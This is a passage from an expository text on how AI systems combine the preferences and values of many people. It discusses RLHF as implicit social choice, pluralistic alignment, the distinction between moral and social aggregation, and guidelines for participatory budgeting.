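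- *At which stage does the system combine the members' views?* Here the theory is most useful, because it shows what each option can lose. A system that keeps meeting new situations has a strong reason to merge rankings, since it can apply a ranking to arguments that nobody has voted on. But the designer should also check the result against the members' own verdicts, or the system may build a stadium that nobody wants.
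- *Which rule does it use?* The impossibility theorems show which combinations of conditions to stop looking for. They leave open which condition a particular group should give up.
- *How does it break ties?* The designer can find out in advance where ties are likely and whether they would change the action. With the vacant site, some way of favouring a plan or a member is unavoidable.
- *What does it do when it accepts nothing, or can't choose between extensions?* The theory identifies these cases, but the machine still needs a default.

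The default action in a deadlock usually favors one side. If the speaker does nothing whenever its stakeholders are deadlocked, it won't report the danger, which is the outcome the privacy argument supported. When Jiminy's precedence rules fail, one option is to leave the device's actions unconstrained. The device's ordinary program then determines what it does, and that program may have been written by the manufacturer, which is a party to the dispute. Another option is to recommend the obligations from a largest possible set of extensions that don't conflict. Liao and colleagues give no general answer, because the right choice may depend on the device and the situation.

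### Training on pooled feedback

Developers of language models usually avoid writing down arguments and values. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If different people made the comparisons, the scores combine their preferences, even if nobody chose a rule for combining them.

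A common version assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer *x* to answer *y* depends on the difference between their scores:

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))))

Suppose each member of a group compares every pair of answers equally often, and the model can give each answer its own score. The best-fitting scores then make each answer's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by their total wins, which is the same ranking the Borda rule gives if each member's choices are consistent.

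Pooled feedback can therefore have the same weakness as the Borda rule. Adding a third answer can change which of the other two scores higher, even if nobody changes their mind about those two. In real training data, most people see only a few pairs, and some pairs may appear more often than others, which makes the aggregation rule even harder to identify.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) describe such training as implicit social choice that often overlooks what social choice theory offers. To support the claim that it is overlooked, they cite a 2024 position paper in which Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice should guide how developers deal with diverse human feedback. According to Baum and Slavkovik, Conitzer and colleagues emphasise strategy-proofness, anonymity and *independence of clones*, which prevents near-copies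 of an option from changing the result.

Pooled feedback has one large advantage over Jiminy, because people can compare answers on any subject without first agreeing on a list of arguments. However, it does not record the reason for each preference. If two people reject a diesel ban, one for the artisans' sake and one because charging stations are missing, their comparisons may look identical. Nobody could then work out from the scores how an offer to build charging stations should change the group's answer.

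It can also hide the disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys methods that try to preserve disagreement and distinguishes three goals, using the example of whether a city should expand car-free streets. A model could present the range of views people hold. It could follow a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility. Or it could reproduce how common each view is, for instance by favouring expansion in half of its answers if half the population does.

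Each goal requires a decision about whose views to represent, and good results for a whole population can hide bad results for groups within it. In one of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities of 80% and 20%, but a model predicts 20% and 80%. The model correctly predicts 50% for the population as a whole, even though it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

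All three goals are better suited to a system that answers questions than to one that has to act. A system that answers questions can describe several views about reporting a danger, but one that acts has to either send the report or not.

### Does asking people avoid the moral questions?

Asking people what they want may seem to spare the designer from deciding what is right. Baum and Slavkovik argue that it only moves the moral decision to another place, where it is often harder to see. They develop a point that Seth Baum, whose work on manipulation concerned the same kind of system, made in 2020. (The Baum of Baum and Slavkovik is Kevin Baum.)

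They distinguish *moral aggregation*, which combines the considerations for and against an option, from *social aggregation*, which combines the views of different people. Their example of moral aggregation is a system that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The photograph shows a naked child, but is in the public domain and historically important.

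| | Naked child | Public domain | Historical importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | for | neutral | against |
| Leave it online | against | for | for |

If the system requires at least two considerations in favour of an option, leaving the post online is the only permissible option. If any consideration against an option excludes it, neither option is permissible. People disagree about which rule is right, so a designer may prefer to let them vote on the post.

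But the vote also requires the designer to choose who takes part, whether they judge the post or the considerations, and how to combine their answers. These choices can change the result and need their own moral justification. For the diesel panel, the choice between voting on the ban and voting on the attacks determines whether diesel cars are banned.

The best reply is that moving a moral decision to the choice of procedure can still be progress. People who will never agree about a diesel ban may agree on a fair way to decide, especially if they choose it before anyone knows whom it will favour. A procedure also covers many decisions, so the group has to argue about it only once. The theorems help structure that argument by showing what is lost under each procedure.

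This seems right, but it supports procedures that people have chosen openly, not an aggregation rule that nobody chose and that emerged from how a developer sampled pairs of answers. Baum and Slavkovik would probably agree. They don't reject social aggregation, but they want its assumptions to be explicit, open to challenge and easy to revise.

Value-based argumentation also requires moral aggregation, because each audience weighs the values for herself and the group then combines the results. The definition of defeat settles part of the moral question before anyone ranks the values, because it compares only two values at a time. Expert 2 ranks the environment above fairness and infrastructure, so neither objection defeats the diesel ban for her. Ten more objections promoting those values wouldn't defeat it either.

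Many people would say that enough small objections can outweigh a large benefit. Baum and Slavkovik set a similar minimal condition for combining values into a score, which is that adding a morally positive consideration must improve the total. They acknowledge that some philosophers doubt whether one should add up considerations at all. A designer who adopts value-based argumentation takes a position in this dispute, perhaps without noticing.

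Baum and Slavkovik also question whether a system should always treat a group's members alike. Such equal treatment, called anonymity, is reasonable in an election, but a group choosing lunch might give priority to the person whose birthday it is, and a hospital's system might give a doctor's judgement special standing. Some matters shouldn't be up to the group. If somebody wants her phone to block images of nudity, averaging her view with those of other users would violate her autonomy.

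The economist Amartya Sen expressed this idea as a condition he called *liberalism*, which gives certain individuals the final say over particular issues. He also proved that a rule can't always satisfy it together with other desirable conditions, including respect for unanimous preferences. Jiminy's precedence rules can express something similar to liberalism. For example, the rule that ranks the user ahead of the law gives her the final say over privacy when there is no danger.

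### Guidelines for combining value systems

Abia Alonso and colleagues offer advice for designers who can't avoid these choices in public policy, especially in *participatory budgets*, where residents propose projects and vote on which ones to fund. In Paris, 137,622 people, about 6.5% of residents, took part in 2023. Research on such budgets has found that low participation favours wealthier citizens, a bias that a model of the whole population's values could help to correct.

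The guidelines concern four choices:

| Choice | One option | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| What does a value mean? | the same for everyone, as when security on the roads means fewer accidents | something different for each person, if the differences are small |
| How much influence do people far from the rest have? | little (*p* = 1), if turnout is high and representative | a lot (*p* = ∞), if a decision matters greatly to a minority |
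| Is the method general or made for one task? | general, for a small town with little money | made for the task, if the consequences are serious |
| Does the group calculate or deliberate? | calculate, if data on individual values exist | deliberate, if such data would cost too much |

The question about meaning matters because two people can rank the same word first and want opposite things. For example, some people think security counts in favour of gun control, while others think it counts in favour of owning a gun. Abia Alonso and colleagues represent a value as two functions, which grade from −1 to 1 how good it is to perform an action in a given context and how good it is to avoid it. Averaging different people's grades could produce a meaning of "security" that nobody holds.

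One remedy is to split the value into public security and personal security. The two sides then disagree about a ranking, which value-based methods can handle. In an argumentation framework, splitting a value would mean relabelling some of the arguments, so a designer should do it before asking anyone for a ranking. Another remedy is to group people with similar interpretations and calculate a separate consensus for each group.

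The advice about *p*, the setting in lp-regression that controls the influence of large disagreements, is less convincing. Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend *p* = ∞ for changes such as replacing stairs with ramps, which few people need but which greatly affect those who do. But this setting gives more influence to people with unusual opinions, regardless of how much they need the change. It would help residents with restricted mobility only if their values were also among the most extreme, and it would equally help a wealthy resident with eccentric views.

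They also suggest a value of *p* between 1 and ∞ to compensate for low turnout among poorer residents. This too would give more influence to whoever is far from the centre. If the problem is that too few poorer residents responded, it would be more direct to give more weight to those who did, and the formula already has a weight for each member.

A task-specific method, such as minimal decision divergence, can target what the group cares about, here the list of projects to fund. But such methods need more data and computing power, and some may be too slow to use. Abia Alonso and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no such method yet existed for combining value systems.

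A town that can't afford a survey could ask a panel of citizens to discuss their values and draft a shared ranking. Discussion can uncover arguments that a questionnaire would miss and encourage voluntary compromises. It can also lead to groupthink or push people further apart, and the same panel might reach a different result on another day. The Delphi method combines both approaches: experts answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds and revise their answers before someone aggregates them.
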